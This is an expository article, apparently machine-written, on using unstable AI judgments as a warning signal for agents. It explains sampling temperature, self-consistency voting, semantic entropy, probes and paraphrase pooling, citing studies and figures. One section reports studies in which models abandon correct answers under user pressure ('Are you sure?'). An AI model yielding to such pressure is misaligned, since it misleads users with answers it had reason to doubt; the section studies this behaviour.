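# Unstable Model Judgments as a Signal for Caution

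## What an unstable judgment is and what it can reveal

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the seconds before the crash, its software had changed the pedestrian's label several times, switching among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Many AI systems change their outputs in this way. A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, and a vision system may switch labels from one video frame to the next. This instability matters most in agents, which are systems that act on their outputs, for example by sending a message, running a command or braking.

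Here, a judgment is any output an agent acts on, such as a label, an answer, a chosen tool or a planned movement. A judgment is unstable when it changes across samples, wordings, models or moments although nothing relevant has changed. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field that increasingly assumes that this instability predicts error and that an agent should slow down, ask, hand over or stop because of it. Researchers used to attach an uncertainty score to a finished output. Many now feed the score back into the running system, for instance to call a search tool only when uncertainty is high. The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of instability and quite poor for others.

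### How a system arrives at a judgment

A classifier computes a score for every label on a fixed list, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the most probable label. This process doesn't have to involve chance. If "bicycle" leads "vehicle" by 51% to 49%, a shadow or a slightly different camera angle can reverse the order, while reversing a lead of 99% to 1% takes a much larger change.

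A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

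Developers can't always choose a model's randomness setting. Claude Opus 5 doesn't accept this setting, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. An agent built on one of these models runs at the provider's default randomness.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of calibration and AUROC. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers labeled "70% sure" are correct. But a system that is right 70% of the time and labels every answer "70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, and nobody could use those labels to pick out the bad answers. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random failure as riskier than a random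 success, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among repeated answers as the score, and reports an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama 3 8B on school arithmetic and 0.69 for GPT-4o on factual questions. Both models are old now, but the gap shows how much the task can matter.

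Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more information could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the input or the world. In theory, one can separate them by comparing many models that fit the same data. The average uncertainty inside each model is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement among the models is the epistemic part. But a deployed language model is a single trained copy. As Lin and colleagues note, the epistemic part is then zero by construction, and all the uncertainty, including any that comes from missing knowledge, is counted as aleatoric. Variation among one model's samples therefore cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present.

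### Why an answer changes

Random sampling is the most common cause of unstable judgments. A model that puts 70% probability on one answer and 30% on another will switch between them from call to call, even though those probabilities stay the same. One switch is weak evidence of how the probability is split, but the rate of switching over many samples can be used to estimate it.

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different responses to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same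 numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is processing. Fixing the order made all 1,000 texts identical. Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the texts didn't change any facts, which is a good reason to compare judgments rather than strings of text.

Rounding can only flip a token when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where "know" leads "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer, while "have" leads by 46.65% to 46.64% in another answer to the same question. All the later reasoning builds on this seemingly harmless choice. Under greedy decoding, a small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across 12 combinations of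 hardware and batch size. The variation vanished with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. A change caused by rounding points to a near-tie between tokens somewhere in the response, but not necessarily between answers.

Wording is another cause of instability. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the answer, the model was responding to the phrasing. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities obey the law of total probability (the chance of rain must equal the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without it). It asks some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". A violation that varies around zero across wordings is noise, but one that stays the same size is a lasting inconsistency, which a count of changed answers would miss.

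Instability works best as a warning when a model lacks knowledge, because a model that doesn't know a fact tends to give varied guesses. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, using 539 questions written in three versions each: one with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer. On average, every score did best on the single-answer questions.

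Uncertainty estimates failed in opposite directions on the other two versions. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two good answers, and a model that has learned both may alternate between them. With N equally good answers, each gets a probability of 1/N, so the model's answers look as uncertain as guesses. On the vague questions, the models almost never responded with a request for clarification. They repeatedly gave answers based on the same reading, which made them look confident. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over distinct meanings, scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions, on a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.43 on questions with several valid answers and 0.44 when the vague questions were combined with the single-answer ones.

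Ambiguity in a question sometimes makes a model's answers disagree. When Nan and colleagues collected answers to the question of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July, while others named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July. The answers contained the relevant facts but differed because "in 1920" was ambiguous. On a question about a flashlight, ten answers split five to five over whether a battery stores electrical or chemical energy, which reflects a gap in knowledge instead. Whether an ambiguity produces disagreement probably depends on whether the model's probabilities are split between the readings.

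The two cases need different responses. For Lin and colleagues, the response to ambiguity is to ask a clarifying question, and the response to a missing fact is to look it up or hand over the decision. Counting disagreements alone would not distinguish the prime minister example from the battery example.

### Revision is not instability

A model may change its answer because of new evidence, which it should, or because of pressure from a user, which it shouldn't. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two separately on four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" On average, the models gave in between 17% of the time (Qwen3-8B) and 74% of the time (Llama 3.2 3B). When the first answer was wrong, the researchers supplied a reference note, and the models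 corrected themselves in 54% to 64% of cases. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including OpenAI's o3, reported lower rates under pressure. A bare "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%.

Discouraging all changes of answer would be a mistake, because it can also make a model less likely to correct its errors. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure to change its answers, its rate of giving in on fact-checking questions fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting itself when shown evidence fell by 49 to 54 points. A rule that treated every changed answer as a warning sign would have much the same flaw, since some changes are corrections.

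A changed answer alone does not show whether evidence or pressure caused it, since both often favor the same conclusion. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates their effects by having the model judge one proposition, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics, in four versions of the case: with or without a relevant finding, and with or without a person urging the conclusion. Matched filler replaces the finding or the urging when either is absent. The effect of evidence is the average shift from adding the finding, and the effect of pressure is the average shift from adding the urging. *BeliefScope* also records how often pressure changes the answer in either direction, because shifts toward the demand and away from it can cancel out, leaving an average near zero.

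Even when a model changes its answer under pressure, the cause can vary. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that on arithmetic, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another changed its answer without recomputing.

So a change in judgment counts as instability if it comes from mere insistence, but not if new and relevant information justifies it. This distinction is harder for a working agent to apply than for an experimenter, because the agent rarely sees the same case again without the new information.

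### What two answers can show

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. Two independent samples disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. This can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

| Chance of a right answer, p | Chance that two samples disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
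| 0.9 | 18% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1% |

The first and last rows have the same value in the middle column. An 18% disagreement rate measured over thousands of pairs gives two solutions for p, 0.9 and 0.1, and more sampling won't show which is correct. The disagreement rate therefore can't distinguish stable knowledge from a stable error, meaning a wrong judgment that the system repeats consistently.

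Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. When two yes-or-no answers to the same question differ, exactly one is right, so an agent that acts on the first has even odds, whatever its chance p of answering that question correctly. Few agents should take an important action at even odds. How much more reliable an agreed pair is than a single answer depends on how p varies across questions. Suppose p is 0.9 on four-fifths of an agent's questions. If p is 0.6 on the rest, a single answer is right 84% of the time and an agreed pair 95%. If p is 0.1 on the rest, a single answer is right 74% of the time and an agreed pair only 79%, because the agent usually gives the same wrong answer twice on those questions.

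Disagreement between samples can reveal errors more often on open-ended questions, because the wrong answers can differ from each other. If the model has a probability p = 0.1 of answering correctly and the other 90% is spread evenly over nine wrong answers, two samples disagree 90% of the time. If the 90% all falls on one wrong answer, they disagree only 18% of the time, as they would on a yes-or-no question with the same p.

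### Bias, variance and the four cases

Statisticians divide error into bias, which repeats in the same way, and variance, which scatters. For the yes-or-no question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1. The average error is then 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the average error of 0.10 is 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance. At p = 0.1, the average error of 0.90 is 0.81 squared bias and the same 0.09 variance. The variance is half the disagreement rate, so comparing samples measures variance but not bias.

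*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of split to language models, generally drawing at least 30 samples per question. The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In a test with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging several samples reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning, since long tasks seem to produce more of the errors that resampling exposes.

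However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that the main formula in that study attributes practically all error to variance whenever the most common answer is correct. A model that errs once in 100 samples and one that errs 40 times would both have a variance share near 100%. This share reflects the kind of errors a model makes much more than their number.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives an example in which the correct answer was 1992. Google's Gemini answered 1875, give or take five years, at temperature 1, and exactly 1870 every time at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a similar warning that a lower temperature may reduce variance only by adding bias.

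Crossing stability with correctness gives four cases.

| | Judgment is right | Judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The agent proceeds, as it should | Stable error: the agent proceeds and disagreement gives no warning |
| Unstable | False alarm, as with several valid answers | Disagreement exposes the error |

An agent can observe whether its judgment is stable, but not whether it is right. Instability is a useful signal to the extent that wrong judgments are unstable more often than right ones. If the two proportions are equal, instability has an AUROC of 0.5 as a predictor of error, however many errors there are. The proportions vary with the system and the task. Researchers have counted stable errors in agents as well as in question answering.

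*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) shows that models can repeat the same wrong answers. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate economics problems five times each at temperature 0, with and without an irrelevant passage in the text. The passage cut accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Where the prompt asked for an explanation, accuracy fell from 62% to 49%, while average consistency, a score that equals 1 when all five answers match, barely changed, from 0.878 to 0.869. Consistency fell slightly in models that reason by default and rose slightly in models with no reasoning mode. Temperature 0 also reduces variation between answers, so ordinary sampling might have exposed more of these errors. No disagreement threshold will catch the errors that do repeat, and Akimitsu instead suggests checks from outside the response, such as a verified answer, an independent solver or a deliberate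 change to the problem.

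## Asking the same question several times

The most direct way to measure instability is to send a model the same prompt several times and compare the answers. The wording and the model stay fixed, so any change comes from random sampling or rounding. Anyone who can query a model can do this without access to its internals or a set of questions with known answers.

### Taking a vote

Self-consistency, the best-known form of repeated sampling, began as a way to raise accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) applied it to questions that have a definite final answer, such as a number. A prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The software samples several of these responses, extracts only the final answer from each (for instance, the number after "The answer is"), and selects the most common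 one.

In one of their problems, a 60-mile bike trip had a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the task was to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model answered 40 because its reasoning left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different methods. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that valid lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do.

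Voting over 40 samples per problem raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. This result is dated, since leading models have long surpassed PaLM and grade-school arithmetic is no longer hard for them, but researchers still use the procedure.

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 41 about 90%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a vote of 41 about 10%.

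The size of the majority can also serve as a confidence score. If seven of ten samples give the most common answer, the agreement score is 70%. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with this score, and suggested treating a low score as a sign of low confidence. But the score can overstate the chance that the answer is right. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that the agreement scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were generally higher than its accuracy on trivia questions, although the two rose together.

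Wang and colleagues tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability that the model gave the chain, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, practically the same as with a plain count, because the model had given nearly the same probability to every chain, right or wrong.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A vote requires answers that software can match exactly. Numbers are easy to match, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) grouped answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread, and called the resulting measure semantic entropy.

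The procedure starts with several sampled answers to one question. A second, much smaller language model compares the answers in pairs, with the question attached to each, and judges whether one entails (logically implies) the other. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgments by hand, the smaller model was right on 93% to 96% of them, depending on the dataset. Finally, the software computes the share p of answers in each group and the entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

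Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. The agreement score is 60%, but other splits with the same agreement score have a different entropy, because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided.

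| Ten samples, grouped by meaning | Agreement score | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

Now suppose the six right answers come in three phrasings, two each of "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Counting distinct strings splits the ten answers into groups of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1, which raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.56 nats. In the extreme case, a model could give the same right answer in ten phrasings and score 2.30 nats, the same as if it had given ten different answers.

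Kuhn and colleagues summed the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. A simpler version counts the answers, as in the Canberra example, so it also works for models whose probabilities aren't available. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that the two versions performed about equally well. They tested six open models on five question sets, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.69.

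The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. They say semantic entropy doesn't help when a model repeats a common misconception it has learned.

Grouping answers introduces its own errors. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Because the full date implies the year but not the reverse, the software put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm. The difference matters for an agent filling in a form that asks for the exact day, but not for one that only needs the year. For an agent, it probably makes sense to group answers by the action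 they would lead to.

Longer texts need another step, because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and broke the texts into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. High entropy among those answers marked the claim as doubtful. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

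### How many samples it takes

Suppose an agent is about to act on an answer, and k fresh samples all match it. If each fresh sample differs from the answer with probability d, then all k match with probability (1 − d)^k. The 95% upper bound on d is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, or d = 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/k when k is reasonably large.

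Three matching samples therefore prove very little. The exact bound for k = 3 is 63%, so the model might give some other answer more than half the time. An answer that the model gives only 70% of the time passes a three-sample check about one time in three. Lowering the bound to 10% takes about 30 matching samples, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

Even 300 matching samples would bound only the disagreement rate, not the error rate, because a wrong answer repeated every time also passes this check. The bound also applies only to the settings that produced the samples. At a temperature near 0, samples will match almost regardless of how reliable the model is on the question.

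Ranking questions by risk takes far fewer samples than showing that a single answer is reliable. Ni and colleagues measured how well Qwen2.5-7B's agreement scores separated right answers from wrong ones, using between two and 20 samples. They tested it on trivia questions from TriviaQA and on questions from 2WikiMultihopQA that require several linked facts.

| Samples, k | Upper bound on disagreement if all match | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA |
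|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.90 | 0.55 |

On TriviaQA, two samples per question provide most of the benefit of ranking answers by agreement, even though two matching samples provide almost no information about whether a particular answer is right. Ranking only requires samples to disagree more often on wrong answers than on right ones across many questions. Going from ten samples to 20 doubles the computation and improves the ranking score by about 0.01. Wang and colleagues similarly advise using five or ten samples, which they found bring most of the accuracy gain from voting. A handful of samples can be enough for an agent that screens thousands of minor decisions, but it gives little assurance to one that is about to do something irreversible.

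### Where agreement tracks correctness

More samples barely helped on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the agreement score stayed close to guessing. Across the ten question sets that Ni and colleagues used, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B with 20 samples ranged from 0.55 on 2WikiMultihopQA to 0.90. Like 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, but the AUROC there was 0.80, so that requirement doesn't explain the low result. Model size doesn't seem to explain it either, since the AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA was only 0.57 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

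Ni and colleagues also trained an add-on to the 7-billion-parameter model that uses the model's internal state to predict whether it will answer correctly. When trained only to predict agreement scores, the add-on did no better on 2WikiMultihopQA than agreement itself (0.54). After further training on 1,000 samples with correctness labels, drawn from several question sets, it reached 0.82. The model's internal state evidently held information about its errors that disagreement among its samples did not show.

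Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) statistically tested the assumption behind these methods in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They drew 30 outputs per case on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and translating questions into database queries, then measured how many words each output shared with the others for the same case. On all eight datasets, right outputs resembled the others more, on average, than wrong outputs did.

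An average over a dataset doesn't help much when an agent has to decide about one question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, each group had to pool about five questions before the difference was statistically significant in 60% of groups. This may be partly because 30 outputs are too few for a significant result on a single question. The question-answering results are also somewhat circular, because Xiao and colleagues counted an answer as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The database queries are better evidence, because the researchers ran each query and checked what it returned. On one set of these queries, similarity to the other outputs predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.76.

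Xiao and colleagues sampled outputs at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5 and found that mixing temperatures strengthened the link between consistency and correctness. Developers can't use this method on models that don't accept a temperature setting.

In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) sorted questions by how many of five reasoning paths reached the same answer. They created the paths by adding random noise to the model's internal state, so their results may not carry over exactly to ordinary sampling. Across five open models and three benchmarks, error rates were typically 40% to 70% where few paths agreed and generally below 15% where all five did. On GSM8K, a small DeepSeek model was right 62% of the time in normal use and 95% of the time on the unanimous questions. But only 31% of the questions were unanimous, so a system that answered only when all five paths agreed would leave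 unanswered about half of the problems the model can solve.

### Wrong answers at zero entropy

Semantic entropy is zero whenever every sample gives the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects a system that answers only when its risk score is low enough. They tested four small models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which consists of medical exam questions without the multiple-choice options. For each question, they had a language model grade one answer generated at a temperature of 0.1, and they computed semantic entropy from ten more generated at a temperature of 1. Accuracy ranged from 17% (Gemma 3 4B on MedicalQA) to 72% (Ministral 8B on TriviaQA).

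Many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA had zero entropy, and a good number of those were wrong. These ties limit how safe a system can become by refusing to answer. Suppose 100 questions have zero entropy and the model is wrong on 20 of them. A threshold can let through all 100 or none, so even the strictest threshold that allows any answers leaves an error rate of 20%.

Phillips and colleagues found that, for Ministral on BioASQ, scores based on entropy couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the model answered hardly any questions. When they chose a threshold that met a strict error target on one batch of questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target.

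They then added a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer, and trained it on graded answers to predict whether the model would be right. Across questions where Qwen's answers had zero entropy, the probe's scores still varied, and wrong answers often got a higher risk score. A second classifier combined the probe with semantic entropy. The AUROC values for TriviaQA show how much the result depended on the model.

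| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps, but their detailed results are more mixed. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in five of the 12 pairings of model and question set and lowered it in seven. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, since each pairing had only about 150 test questions. The largest drop was for Ministral on MedicalQA, from 0.772 to 0.628. Adding the probe to the average probability of the answer's tokens, a score that takes less compute, helped more consistently, raising AUROC in ten of the 12 pairings.

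The case for the probe is stronger at the cautious end of the scale. For Ministral on BioASQ, the probe lowered the floor even though AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791. AUROC covers all the questions, whereas the floor depends on those the score ranks safest, which are the ones a cautious agent would act on.

All four models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the answers were short and factual. Phillips and colleagues note that frontier models may fail differently, and that the pattern may not extend to long answers or multi-step reasoning. A probe also requires graded examples and access to the model's internals, and most developers who rent a frontier model don't have that access.

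*HACK* (2025) also reports that Mistral models hallucinated answers that counted as certain under semantic entropy, and did so more often at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

### Varied answers that are all adequate

Good answers can vary too, as the question about the English Civil War showed. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, argue that this makes semantic entropy a poor guide on open-ended questions such as "What is a date?", where a model might describe a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting.

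Ilia and Aziz propose checking whether each sampled answer is acceptable, instead of whether the answers agree. A judge, which can be another language model, labels each answer as adequate or not, and the share of adequate answers becomes the confidence score. They tested this on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using two sets of questions and a next-word prediction task. The new score predicted errors better than semantic entropy in nearly every comparison, on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Semantic entropy still did worse on 50 ambiguous questions when people grouped the answers by hand, so better grouping would not have closed the gap.

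The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the judge adds its own knowledge. On the reading-comprehension questions, the judge was Mistral Nemo, a much newer model than OPT, and it was given the passage containing the answer. An agent with such a judge could also have it check the one answer the agent is about to use, which would make the repeated samples less important.

Ilia and Aziz seem right that semantic entropy suits questions where all correct answers share one meaning. But agents often face choices with more than one good answer. A coding agent may have two good ways to fix a bug, and choosing differently on each run is harmless if both work. Disagreement about a fact that the choice depends on, such as which function causes the bug, is a better reason to stop.

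### How training changes the spread of answers

Repeated sampling can expose an error only if the model's answers vary when it is wrong. Several studies have found that models produce a narrower range of outputs after post-training, the stage that teaches a text-prediction model to follow instructions and solve problems. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured the semantic entropy of features such as genre and location. Instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy than the base models, and larger tuned models mostly had less variety than smaller ones.

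Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a reward, is often blamed for making the model's answers less varied. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes the resulting loss of entropy as possibly one of the central challenges in scaling post-training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that variety also falls earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

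*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related models, "Think" and "Instruct", through the same three stages of post-training. Think lost its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct lost it during the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, widened the range of meanings in Think's outputs on most tasks and narrowed it further in Instruct's. Both models went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, so its effect probably depends on how much variety the earlier stages leave.

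Developers may not be able to undo the narrowing just by changing how they sample, according to evidence cited in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026).

These are measurements of variety, though, not of how well disagreement predicts error. Losing variety could even improve the signal if the loss were mostly on questions the model gets right, because there would be fewer false alarms. The signal gets worse when unstable errors become stable. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, so that two samples disagree 48% of the time. If training reduces the chance of a right answer to 5%, two samples disagree less than 10% of the time, and the error is much harder to notice.

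Xiao and colleagues provide a little evidence on error detection. On two of their three query datasets, they found a weaker link between consistency and correctness in a DeepSeek model fine-tuned to write database queries than in Code Llama without such tuning. They suggest that wrong outputs may vary less after fine-tuning, but other differences between the two models may account for the gap. Reasoning models can still vary too, as o4-mini did in tests by Hägele and colleagues. For now, it would be sensible to recheck agreement against known answers whenever the model changes.

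The clearest danger is training that rewards agreement among a model's own answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyzes a method that needs no answer key, in which a model samples several answers to each problem and is rewarded for those that match the majority. This pushes the model toward the answer that was most common at the start, even if it is wrong. The right answer can disappear from the samples early in training, and then even a reliable checker can't pick it out. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses onto one answer but doesn't prevent the collapse.

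## Rewording the question

Resampling keeps the wording fixed, so it can't show how much an answer depends on the wording. A model may give one answer almost every time under one phrasing and the opposite answer almost every time under another. In the invented example below, an agent checks whether a patient can combine two drugs by sampling five answers to each of three paraphrases.

| Wording | Sampled answers | Share of yes |
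|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to combine drug A with drug B? | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 100% |
| Can a patient safely take drug A together with drug B? | yes, yes, no, yes, yes | 80% |
| Are drug A and drug B safe in combination? | no, no, no, no, no | 0% |

An agent would get a unanimous yes if it used only the top wording and a unanimous no if it used only the bottom one.

We can split the variation by counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The variance is again p(1 − p), where p is now the share of yes answers. The three wordings have variances of 0, 0.16 and 0, so the average variation within wordings is 0.053. All 15 answers together are 60% yes, with a variance of 0.24. The remaining 0.187, about 78% of the total, is the variation between wordings. It equals the average squared distance of the three shares (1, 0.8 and 0) from 0.6.

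A model that answered yes three times out of five under every wording would also have a total variance of 0.24, but all of it would be within wordings. Resampling any one wording would reveal that model's uncertainty but would mostly miss the uncertainty in the table.

### Pooling answers across wordings

The general procedure is to write several paraphrases of a question, check that each keeps the meaning, and sample the same number of answers to each. The next step is to pool the answers and work out how much of the variation lies between wordings. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this procedure on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For example, they paraphrased "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

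Most answers aren't a yes or a no, so Cox and colleagues turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar answers close together. They compute the variance at each position in the list across the answers, then add up the variances. The total splits into within and between parts, as in the drug example. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure doesn't sort answers into separate groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as nearly the same.

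They then asked how best to use a fixed number of samples. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions from each set.

| Wordings × samples per wording | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

One sample from each of six wordings did slightly better than 12 samples from one wording. Rewording also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.756 to 0.803 on TriviaQA with six samples, so the gain doesn't depend on the new measure. AUROC measures only ranking, although Cox and colleagues describe these results as calibration.

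Changing the temperature also raised AUROC but made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, and it helped more than adding irrelevant tokens or varying the system message (the standing instructions that come before a user's question).

Taking one sample per wording detects uncertainty efficiently, but it can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the wording, because the variation within each wording is invisible. Even with more samples, some variation between wordings is due to chance. If a model ignored the wording entirely, its five answers to one paraphrase would still differ a little from its five answers to another. Cox and colleagues put the share expected from chance at one divided by the number of samples per wording. In the drug example, that is 20%, far below the 78% found there.

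They also compared two versions of Llama 2 7B, using 12 samples per question. Going from one wording to six raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version, which had gone through post-training, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. On Natural Questions, the chat version gained 0.05 and the base version almost nothing. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. If samples under one wording are too uniform to be informative, new wordings can restore some of the lost variation.

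Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat version is also more sensitive to wording, since a larger share of its variation lies between wordings, but this evidence is weaker. To avoid dividing by zero, their formula adds a small constant to the between-wording variation and twice that constant to the total, so a question with 12 identical answers gets a share of 50%. If such questions stay in the average, a model that repeats itself more will look more sensitive to wording whenever the share expected by chance is below 50%. With two samples per wording, the share expected by chance is also 50%, and the two versions are almost level on TriviaQA, at 53.5% for chat and 52.8% for base.

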